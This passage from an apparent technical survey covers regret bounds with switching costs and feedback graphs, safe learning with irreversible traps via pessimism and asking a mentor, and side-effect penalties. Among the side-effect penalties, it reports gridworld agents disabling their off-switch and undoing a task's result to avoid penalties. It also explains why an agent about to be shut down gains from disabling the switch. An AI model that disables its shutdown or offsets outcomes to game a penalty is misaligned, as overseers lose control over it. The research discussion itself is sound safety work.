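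They also prove that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is unavoidable, up to a logarithmic factor, when every arrow runs in both directions and at least one pair of actions has no arrow between them. The question remained partly open for graphs with one-way arrows.

### A probe that lasts as long as it pays

The smallest such graph has two actions, one that reveals the charges for both and one that reveals nothing. Researchers call this problem apple tasting, because people find out how good an apple is only by tasting it. The storage agent faces this problem if, while the volume is connected, it can learn from a log of reads what the charge for disconnecting would have been, but nobody tells it about failures while the volume is disconnected.

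Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, give a simple rule for this case. The agent normally leaves the volume disconnected. In each round it starts a probe with a small probability $\kappa$, by reconnecting the volume. It then adds up the charges for being connected, minus those it would have incurred if disconnected. While this running difference is negative, connection has been the cheaper option since the probe began, so the agent stays. Otherwise, it disconnects the volume again. One probe might go like this:

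| Round of the probe | Charge if connected | Charge if disconnected | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |

The agent disconnects the volume after the third round, having lost 0.3 by probing and 2 by switching twice. For any finished probe, the difference was zero or negative before the last round, and one round changes it by at most 1, so the total loss is at most 3, including the switches. The agent starts at most $\kappa T$ probes on average, so its regret against leaving the volume disconnected throughout is at most $3\kappa T$.

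Keeping the volume connected throughout might have been better. The agent then loses in rounds when the volume is disconnected and connection would have been cheaper. If later rounds cancel that advantage, it has lost nothing overall. If they never cancel it, a probe started in that round would have continued to the end. The agent misses at most $1/\kappa$ of these rounds on average before a probe starts in one, and each miss adds at most 1 to its loss. Including the finished probes, its regret is at most

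$$\frac1\kappa+3\kappa T.$$

With $\kappa=1/\sqrt T$, this is $4\sqrt T$, or 4,000 over a million rounds.

An agent that fixed the length of its probes would stay too long when connection was worse and leave too early when it was better. This rule achieves order $\sqrt T$ because the action that reveals both charges is also one of the two candidates, so the agent doesn't need to switch if that action turns out to be better.

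### Which feedback keeps learning fast?

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that what works for two actions also decides the matter for any number. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible exactly when, for every pair of actions, at least one of the two shows the charges of both. They call such a graph strongly revealing. Up to logarithmic factors, every feedback graph falls into one of three regimes:

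| Feedback | Growth of regret | Over a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| In every pair, one action shows both charges | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Every charge is visible from some action, but at least one pair fails the condition | $\gamma^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 if $\gamma=1$, 100,000 if $\gamma=1{,}000$ |
| At least one charge is never visible | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

The last row has a short proof. Suppose no action reveals the charge of action X, which is either 0 in every round or 1 in every round. Action Y always has a charge of 1/2, and any other actions have a charge of 1. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it behaves the same way. Each round spent on an action other than X adds at least 1/2 to the regret if X's charge is 0, and each round spent on an action other than Y adds at least 1/2 if X's charge is 1. Every round falls into at least one of these groups,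 so the two regrets add up to at least $T/2$, and one of them is at least $T/4$.

An agent can keep its regret at order $\sqrt T$ even if no single action shows every charge. Suppose A shows the charges of A and B, B shows those of B and C, and C shows those of C and A. In each pair of actions, one shows both charges, so the agent can compare the two without switching. If A stops showing the charge of B, neither A nor B shows both of their charges, and regret rises to order $T^{2/3}$.

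An action that shows everything is not always enough either. Suppose servers U and V each show only their own charge, and the agent can also spend a round on an audit that shows all the charges. The adversary sets the charge for every audit to 1, so an audit is useful only for what it reveals. The adversary also adds separate noise to the charges of U and V, so the difference shown by one audit is mostly noise, and the agent needs many audits to find the better server. Whether it learns by auditing or by switching, its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. In the storage example, by contrast, the agent could keep looking from the connected state for as long as it liked, because that state might itself be the right choice.

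The condition also fails for two actions when taking either one reveals only the other's charge. If switching is free, an agent can keep its regret on such a pair to order $\sqrt T$, as it can with bandit feedback, so the switching cost causes all of the extra loss.

The probing rule does not extend directly to the cycle of A, B and C, because the agent should rest at B and probe from A for the pair A and B, but rest at C for B and C, and at A for C and A. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace the fixed rule with probabilities. The agent usually keeps its action and occasionally moves at random, and each comparison it sees makes a move to the action with the lower charge slightly more likely. It knows how much it changed the probabilities, so it can correct its estimates of the charges. The charges it avoids by moving towards better actions make up for the errors in those estimates. It also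 varies how often it moves from one block to the next, because some differences between actions last a few rounds and others last thousands.

With more actions, the method relies on the fact that if one action in every pair shows the other, a few actions together show all the rest. An action picked at random shows about half of the others on average, so about ten are enough for 1,000 actions. The regret therefore depends on the number of actions only through logarithms.

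Except for the claims about running time, everything in the paper is also proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version, and separate copies of the model checked that it matched the paper. The researchers then reviewed the copies' reports.

The general method is still far from practical use. Its regret bound contains a factor of $2^{40}$, about a trillion, a problem the two-action rule does not have. For three actions, the bound improves on never switching only after more than $10^{31}$ rounds.

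### Choosing what to observe

A company that can add monitoring should look at its options in pairs. With 10 options, full information takes 90 connections, because each option must show the charges of the 9 others. The pairwise condition takes 45, one per pair, provided that each option also shows its own charge. Removing any one of the 45 brings back the slower rate. If the company can add only a few connections, it should first add them from the options it is most likely to keep, since an agent loses little by observing from an action it would choose anyway.

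This advice assumes charges between 0 and 1. If a charge can reach 1,000 while a switch still costs 1, dividing everything by 1,000 gives the standard setting with a switching cost of 0.001. Under bandit feedback, regret over a million rounds is then of order 1,000 in the new units, or 1,000,000 in the original ones. That averages only 1 a round, but the same total could come from 1,000 charges of the maximum size, so a bound on total regret does not protect an agent that could not withstand even one of them.

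An agent with low regret can also do badly if the best single action is bad. In the earlier coin-toss example, an agent with zero regret can lose as much as a fixed choice that is wrong about half the time.

The results also assume that past actions affect later costs only through the switching cost. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2013) let each charge depend on the agent's two previous actions as well as its current one. Regret then grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$ even with full information. If charges can depend on any past action, no matter how old, an adversary can make regret grow in proportion to $T$. Deleting a live volume has this kind of effect, because it can raise the charges in every later round whatever the agent does next.

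## Can an agent learn safely when one mistake may be permanent?

An agent that has deleted a live volume may be in a trap, a state or set of states with poor rewards and no way out. Agents usually learn by trying every action and going back to the best one, but an agent in a trap cannot go back.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand.

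Let the high reward be 1 a round and the low reward 0. Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability $q$, and $T$ rounds follow. If the first action leads to Heaven, the agent loses $(1-q)T$ on average compared with an agent that knew where each action led. If it leads to Hell, the agent loses $qT$ on average. The two losses add up to $T$ for any $q$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. A longer run doesn't help, because the initial choice fixes all the later rewards.

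A safe third option does not solve the problem either. Suppose keeping a volume earns a reward of 1/2 each round and reveals nothing, while deleting it leads to Heaven or Hell. As with an action whose charge is never visible, the agent loses 1/2 every round in one case or the other, so its total loss is at least $T/4$ in at least one of them. If someone can defend a probability for each outcome, the agent can still choose by expected value, but no method can guarantee a small loss in both cases.

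### How standard theory avoids traps

Most learning theory assumes there are no traps, meaning mistakes an agent can't recover from. One common assumption is that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Another is that someone regularly resets the agent to its starting state, as when a video game restarts. Kosoy (2019) objects in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that the first assumption rules out fatal mistakes and the second makes them acceptable during training. Neither assumption suits an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, unless it can train in a simulator that reproduces real conditions well enough.

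Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the reachability assumption is riskier than most simplifications. A method designed for a world where every mistake is recoverable may fail completely in a world with traps, whereas one designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape.

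Researchers can also hide the problem in the way they measure regret. Some compare the agent in each round with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. Suppose an agent enters Hell in the first of 1,000 rounds. The best policy also earns nothing from there, so the agent has no regret in the other 999 rounds. By this measure, an agent that destroys a company's only records and then does as well as anyone could without them counts as a success. If the best policy instead starts where the agent started and follows its own path, it reaches Heaven, and the agent's regret is 999.

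### Why thorough exploration can end in a trap

Cohen and colleagues show that even the lenient measure leads to trouble if an agent must eventually do well in every possible world. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer program could simulate,

$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1 as $t$ grows. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before round $t$, $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's future rewards, and $V^*$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. Since both values start from the agent's present position, an agent in a trap meets the standard. Cohen and colleagues remark that it is "(finally) acting optimally".

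The first step of their argument is that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep returning to every course of action in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent has deleted 50 volumes of a certain kind, nothing good came of it, and it never deletes another although it keeps finding more. A second world could match the real one until the 51st deletion, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it would miss the maximum rewards forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies however many volumes it has deleted, and to any other course of action.

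The second step is to calculate the risk of repeated attempts. If one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If it keeps trying indefinitely, it is certain to be destroyed.

The exact theorem is that, with probability 1, any event, good or bad, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some point on, there is no recognisable, recurring opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance. An agent can therefore avoid a trap if the trap becomes inaccessible before the agent falls into it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because they think a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to. They concede that the word does not fit a chess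 program.

The proof needs one assumption about the real world, that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. Without this assumption, the agent might already be doing so well that an imaginary heaven would offer nothing more. A nearly identical theorem holds for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time.

Neither theorem specifies when the fatal attempt will happen. An agent might run for its whole working life without reaching it, so the theorems do not predict how often real agents will destroy themselves. The result also depends on a very strict standard. Few people would keep deleting volumes on the chance that the next deletion brings endless reward. Cohen and colleagues themselves conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent in a dangerous world, and that an agent can reasonably stop exploring.

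One of their examples shows how an agent that acts on probabilities can stop testing an action too early. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown round. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the switch never happening and 1/4 to its having already happened, and it discounts rewards by 10% per round. On a scale where always taking the first action is worth 0.5, testing the second once at the start is worth 0.5875. If a test in round 100 fails, the agent's probability that the switch will never happen rises to at least 102/103. Another test is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stop testing, even though this means it would miss a switch in round 200.

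### Knowing a safe policy, or assuming the worst

The simplest solution is to tell the agent something about the danger. Its designers may tell it exactly which actions are catastrophic or give it a policy that is always safe. If keeping every volume is safe, the storage agent has such a policy, but following it frees no space, so the agent still has to learn when to delete a volume. Plaut and colleagues note that the methods that start from a safe policy also rely on periodic resets.

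Pessimism requires less of the designers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world and revises these probabilities as it observes more. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a level $\beta$, then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models.

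Suppose the storage agent assigns 97% probability to a model in which deleting the volume is harmless and 3% to one in which deletion ends all reward. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the harmless model alone meets the threshold, and the agent deletes the volume. If $\beta$ is 0.99, the agent must also consider the harmful model. The worst-case reward for deletion is then zero, so the agent prefers to keep the volume if doing so yields a positive reward in both models.

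Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent will probably not cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it which events to avoid. For any event $E$, imagine a model identical to the true one except that all rewards stop once $E$ happens. Until it happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can make the agent favour one over the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the harmful model in its set and avoids any action that would cause $E$. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

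$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability the agent gave the harmful model at the start.

This can require extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is one in a million, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting a mentor choose all the actions for a while, which would rule out many wrong models and raise the weight of the true one. But this cannot raise the weight of the harmful model relative to the true one, because the two fit an uneventful period equally well.

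A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter also let it defer to the mentor. It defers when, under a plausible model of the world and the mentor, the mentor could earn noticeably more reward, or when every option has a worst case of zero reward. In the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls towards zero. The mentor can still cause an unprecedented event, since the theorem covers only the agent's own choices.

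Cohen and Hutter argue that a pessimistic agent can do better than one that simply imitates the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is. For complex tasks, they offer only the informal argument that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent's beliefs when the set of models is large, but hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefit.

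### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's agent also starts with a list of hypotheses, but it judges safety by what the advisor might do. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves. In every round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and watches. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a chance of more than some minimum $\epsilon$ of taking the best long-run action.

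The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise the action is safe under all of them, because an advisor who never enters a trap might take it.

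For example, the storage agent may be unsure whether the advisor ever deletes a volume without a backup. It finds a stale-looking volume with no backup and delegates the decision to the advisor. If the advisor deletes the volume, the agent can discard the hypothesis that the advisor never does this. The agent also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, so it has a small chance of discarding the true one and then making a fatal mistake.

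If the agent plans over about $H$ rounds, its regret is of order $H^{3/4}$ and it delegates of order $H^{1/4}$ times. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, its regret is about 31,600 and it delegates only about 32 times. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can do much better than its advisor. An advisor who acts safely but picks the best action only 1% of the time can still teach the agent.

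These figures depend heavily on the number $N$ of hypotheses on the list, because the regret bound grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. With 100 hypotheses, this factor multiplies the bound by 1,000, and the bound becomes meaningful only for horizons above about $10^{12}$ rounds. Kosoy's proof also requires that the numbers of states and actions be finite and that the true hypothesis be on the list.

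### Keeping the total risk low

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of hypotheses and let the agent judge new situations by their similarity to old ones. They also change the objective, so that the agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs across rounds. Each payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

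The product of the payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds loses only 0.001 per round on average, which would be an excellent result in most of learning theory. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 1,000 rounds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

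The agent never sees these payoffs, since people observe whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what action they would take in the present situation. To use that answer elsewhere, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

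$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $L$ is a constant and the double bars measure distance. If $L$ is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's answer from one of them in the other changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.002.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its chance of catastrophe can approach 1 even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections when it asks about one.

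Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000 of them. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The result assumes that the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. It no longer holds if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class is simple enough to learn when no catastrophe is possible. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "delete volumes that have been idle for more than $c$ days", it is 1, because $c$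 can be set to keep or delete any single volume, but no value of $c$ makes the rule delete a volume idle for 10 days and keep one idle for 50.

An adversary can still force repeated mistakes on a simple rule like this by always presenting an idle time halfway between the longest one the mentor keeps and the shortest one the mentor deletes, and declaring every guess wrong. The theorem rules this out by requiring one of two conditions. Either the class has finite VC dimension and the situations include some randomness, which prevents the adversary from aiming at an ever narrower range, or the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes even this adversary can force.

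### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Under either condition, a simple algorithm works. The agent gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following and uses the weights to propose an action. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen a different action. Before taking a proposed action, it looks for a past situation, within a set distance of the current one, in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

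Suppose the storage agent proposes to delete a volume, and the set distance is 0.05. If the mentor deleted a volume 0.02 away, the agent goes ahead. If the nearest volume the mentor deleted is 0.3 away, the agent asks. It asks even if the mentor kept a volume only 0.01 away, because only a past deletion counts as a precedent for deleting.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits how much risk each departure adds. The total extra risk is at most the product of these two limits. A smaller allowed distance makes each mistake less dangerous but makes the agent ask more questions.

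### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing, so the 2024 paper left open whether an agent in a world with traps and no resets can keep both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than $T$. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can, using essentially the same algorithm. Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and follow their own paths, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has large regret. The proof turns a solution to an easy problem into solutions to harder ones in three steps, which the paper calls reductions.

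It begins with an ordinary learner designed to see the mentor's answer after every round. To save questions, the agent asks at random in only $k$ of the $T$ rounds on average, and the learner is trained only on those. These rounds are a fair sample, so the agent makes about $T/k$ times as many mistakes overall as it does in the sample. In a million rounds with 31,600 random questions, a learner that makes one mistake in the sampled rounds makes about 32 in all.

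Adding the distance check makes each mistake less dangerous. If the agent acts alone only within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a precedent, a mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, 32 mistakes add at most 0.032.

Getting from low risk to high reward requires no change to the algorithm. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the agent's state and action in round $t$, let $s_t^m$ be the mentor's state, and let $r$ be the reward. The regret is the average value of

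$$\sum_t\bigl[r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\bigr]+\sum_t\bigl[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

The first sum measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the second how much worse its actions are in those states. The agent never observes the risks, so the bound on total risk holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore define a catastrophe as any drift away from the states the mentor would have reached. If the total extra risk is at most $R$, the first sum averages at most $R$ per round, or $TR$ in total, and the second sum is at most $R$. Regret is therefore at most $(T+1)R$.

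For states described by $n$ measurements, such as a volume's size, age and idle time, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The exponent is always below 1, so regret per round and questions per round both shrink towards zero. For a million rounds, with $L=1$, the orders of magnitude are:

| | $n=1$ | $n=5$ |
|---|---|---|
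| Exponent | 3/4 | 11/12 |
| Greatest distance from a precedent | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Mistakes | 32 | 3 |
| Total extra risk | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Questions to the mentor | 31,600 | 316,000 |
| Regret | 31,600 | 316,000 |

With one measurement, the agent asks in about 3% of rounds. With five, it asks in nearly a third, and it would need about $10^{24}$ rounds to bring that down to 1%. With 100 measurements, which is not many for an agent that reads files and web pages, it would ask about 934,000 questions in a million rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but most agents would have to ask the mentor in nearly every round.

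The exponent is so high because the number of different situations an agent must learn about multiplies with each new measurement. Traps are not the cause, since Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for worlds in which every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues expect that a record of past decisions would remove the need to ask about every region and could improve the bounds considerably. A company that has kept its administrators' decisions about old volumes already has such a record.

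A bound on total regret does not rule out a rare disaster. A regret of 31,600 over a million rounds could come from a 3% chance of losing nearly everything at the start.

### What the mentor must know

All of these guarantees ensure only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent may cause one too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists it may be better not to use AI at all. This addresses careless mentors but not harms that nobody can foresee. If no inventory lists the billing program's connection, a careful administrator may delete the volume as readily as the agent would, and the agent would then have zero regret even though the data was lost.

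The mentor must also answer in time to prevent the deletion, so the agent must be able to wait before acting. In ordinary online learning, the agent sees the right answer after choosing, which is soon enough if it can make up for a mistake later. The theorems also assume that the mentor answers every question equally well, although a real person would tire.

In these models, the mentor chooses an action instead of reviewing one that the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter suggest preferring this because a mentor might never stumble into a complicated failure, yet fail to recognise the steps that lead to one. For example, an administrator choosing for herself might leave an unfamiliar volume alone, but see nothing wrong with a plausible plan that ends in deleting it. Guarantees that rely on what the mentor would do therefore do not carry over to a mentor who only approves or rejects.

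### Can the agent tell what is unfamiliar?

Local generalization fails if two situations look alike but require different actions. Two volumes might have the same size, age and idle time, but a billing program might read only one of them every month. If the agent's description of the volumes leaves out that program, the distance between them is zero, and a precedent for deleting one seems to justify deleting the other.

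Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous above 3 mm. They reply that a better description would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know that description or the constant $L$ as long as it can find the distance to the nearest precedent. This works when the relevant fact is somewhere in what the agent sees, so it does not help with the billing program's hidden connection. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of full observability is limiting. But they also prove that without local generalization an agent cannot avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policy is simple, so some assumption of this kind is necessary.

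Measuring the distance correctly is hard too. The theorem requires the agent to recognise every unfamiliar situation, and Plaut and colleagues describe reliable detection as a major open problem. Even a few misses could invalidate the guarantee. In the example with one measurement, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.001. If it wrongly took the situation for familiar in 5% of those cases, it would make one or two mistakes with no limit on the damage.

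Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because preparing the set of candidate policies takes too much computation. They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. Their current model doesn't allow this because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. If the storage agent disconnected a volume and a service failed for an hour, the algorithm would ignore the failure, even though the failure is strong evidence about what deletion would do.

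## How can an agent tell beforehand whether an action can be undone?

An agent that could recognise irreversible actions in advance could limit its questions and checks to those. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers have tried measuring how many options an action would remove, or training the agent to predict whether it could return to its earlier state. For agents that use software tools, people declare for each tool whether and how its effects can be undone.

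### Measuring lost options

Suppose an agent's reward depends only on how fast it crosses a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent will break the vase, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop a cooking agent from breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward in each round:

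$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent still breaks the eggs if the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

The simplest choice for $d$ is 1 if the agent can no longer reach the baseline state and 0 if it can. But this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability considers every state instead:

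$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability of ever getting from state $x$ to state $y$. The formula gives the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. In another version, $R$ also falls with the number of steps needed to get from $x$ to $y$, so the agent incurs a penalty for making a state harder to reach as well as for making it unreachable.

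For a small example, take a corridor of four squares, with an agent on square 1 and a box on square 2. The agent can push the box but not pull it. There are six possible arrangements: the box on square 2 with the agent on 1, the box on 3 with the agent on 1 or 2, and the box on 4 with the agent on 1, 2 or 3. The agent can reach all six from the start, but each push removes some:

| Pushes | Arrangements still reachable | Penalty for losing the starting state | Relative reachability |
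|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

Under the simple measure, an agent that has pushed once gets no further penalty for pushing again. Relative reachability triples the penalty for the second push.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of squares, where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. Pushing the box into a corner is quickest, but the agent can never get it out. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. Even then, the push isn't exactly reversible, because an agent that moves the box back ends up on the other side of it. Agents with the simple penalty pushed the box into the corner, and agents with relative reachability pushed it to the right.

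### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalized for changes that other people cause. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer who will eat it. Eaten sushi cannot be restored, so agents using relative reachability with this baseline took the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. A storage agent with the same baseline might try to stop colleagues from deleting their own files.

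The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline in every later round. In the tests, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

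*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing in that round only. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so there is no further penalty to offset.

A comparison over one round misses delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two rounds later, it is still intact when the agent makes the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes its latest action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips that action too. For the storage agent, the simulation would have to run for at least 27 days to show that deleting the volume on the 3rd makes the bills fail on the 30th.

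Both inaction baselines also treat the results of doing nothing as acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An agent managing storage on a disk that is filling up has the same problem, because it incurs no penalty for destroying records that would have been lost if it had done nothing.

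### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner and colleagues measure lost options by the rewards an agent could still earn. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that need have nothing to do with its task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could earn on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

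$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

and the agent then maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_iQ_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for its task and $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. Suppose the storage agent has three auxiliary goals:

| Goal | Achievable if it does nothing | Achievable if it deletes the volume | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
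| Serve the website | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Send the bills | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Store new logs | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 9 |

With $\lambda=0.67$, Turner and colleagues' default, the agent subtracts $0.67\times9/20$, or about 0.3, from its reward for deleting the volume. If that reward is 1, the agent still deletes the volume. With $\lambda=3$, it would subtract 1.35 and leave the volume alone.

The penalty also applies to gains, such as the extra room for logs. Turner and colleagues include gains so that the penalty covers disabling an off-switch. An agent that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to earn anything, so disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty for losses alone would allow this.

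Here too, a comparison over one round is too short. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every round the agent stays on, and the agent discounts rewards by 0.4% a round. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it in the next round is worth 249, so the penalty is 1. If the agent instead compares a future in which it stays on with one in which it is off, the penalty is about 250.

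Turner and colleagues tested seven kinds of agent in five gridworlds, and only the full version of their method passed all five tests. An agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline disabled its off-switch and put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains as well as losses, so the tests do not show that counting rewards is better than counting states.

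In these tests, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effects. Turner and colleagues argue that this works because different goals often depend on the same things. Breaking a machine, for example, makes it harder to produce anything the machine helps make.

Exact relative reachability is impractical outside small worlds because it compares every pair of states. Twenty files that may each be present or absent give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal.

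Both methods depend on the agent's model of the world. If the model leaves out the billing program's connection to the volume, the agent expects to send the bills as before. The change for that goal is then 0, and the agent is penalized only for the extra room for logs.

Later work tries to make these penalties easier to use. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the agent gets an extra reward for remaining able to do tasks it might receive later. The version with a baseline avoided both side effects and interference in every gridworld tested. A larger world would require a learned approximation, which was less reliable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the achievable rewards with any scoring function and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is working. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes but, like a bound on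 regret, does not limit the size of any one loss.

### Learning whether there is a way back

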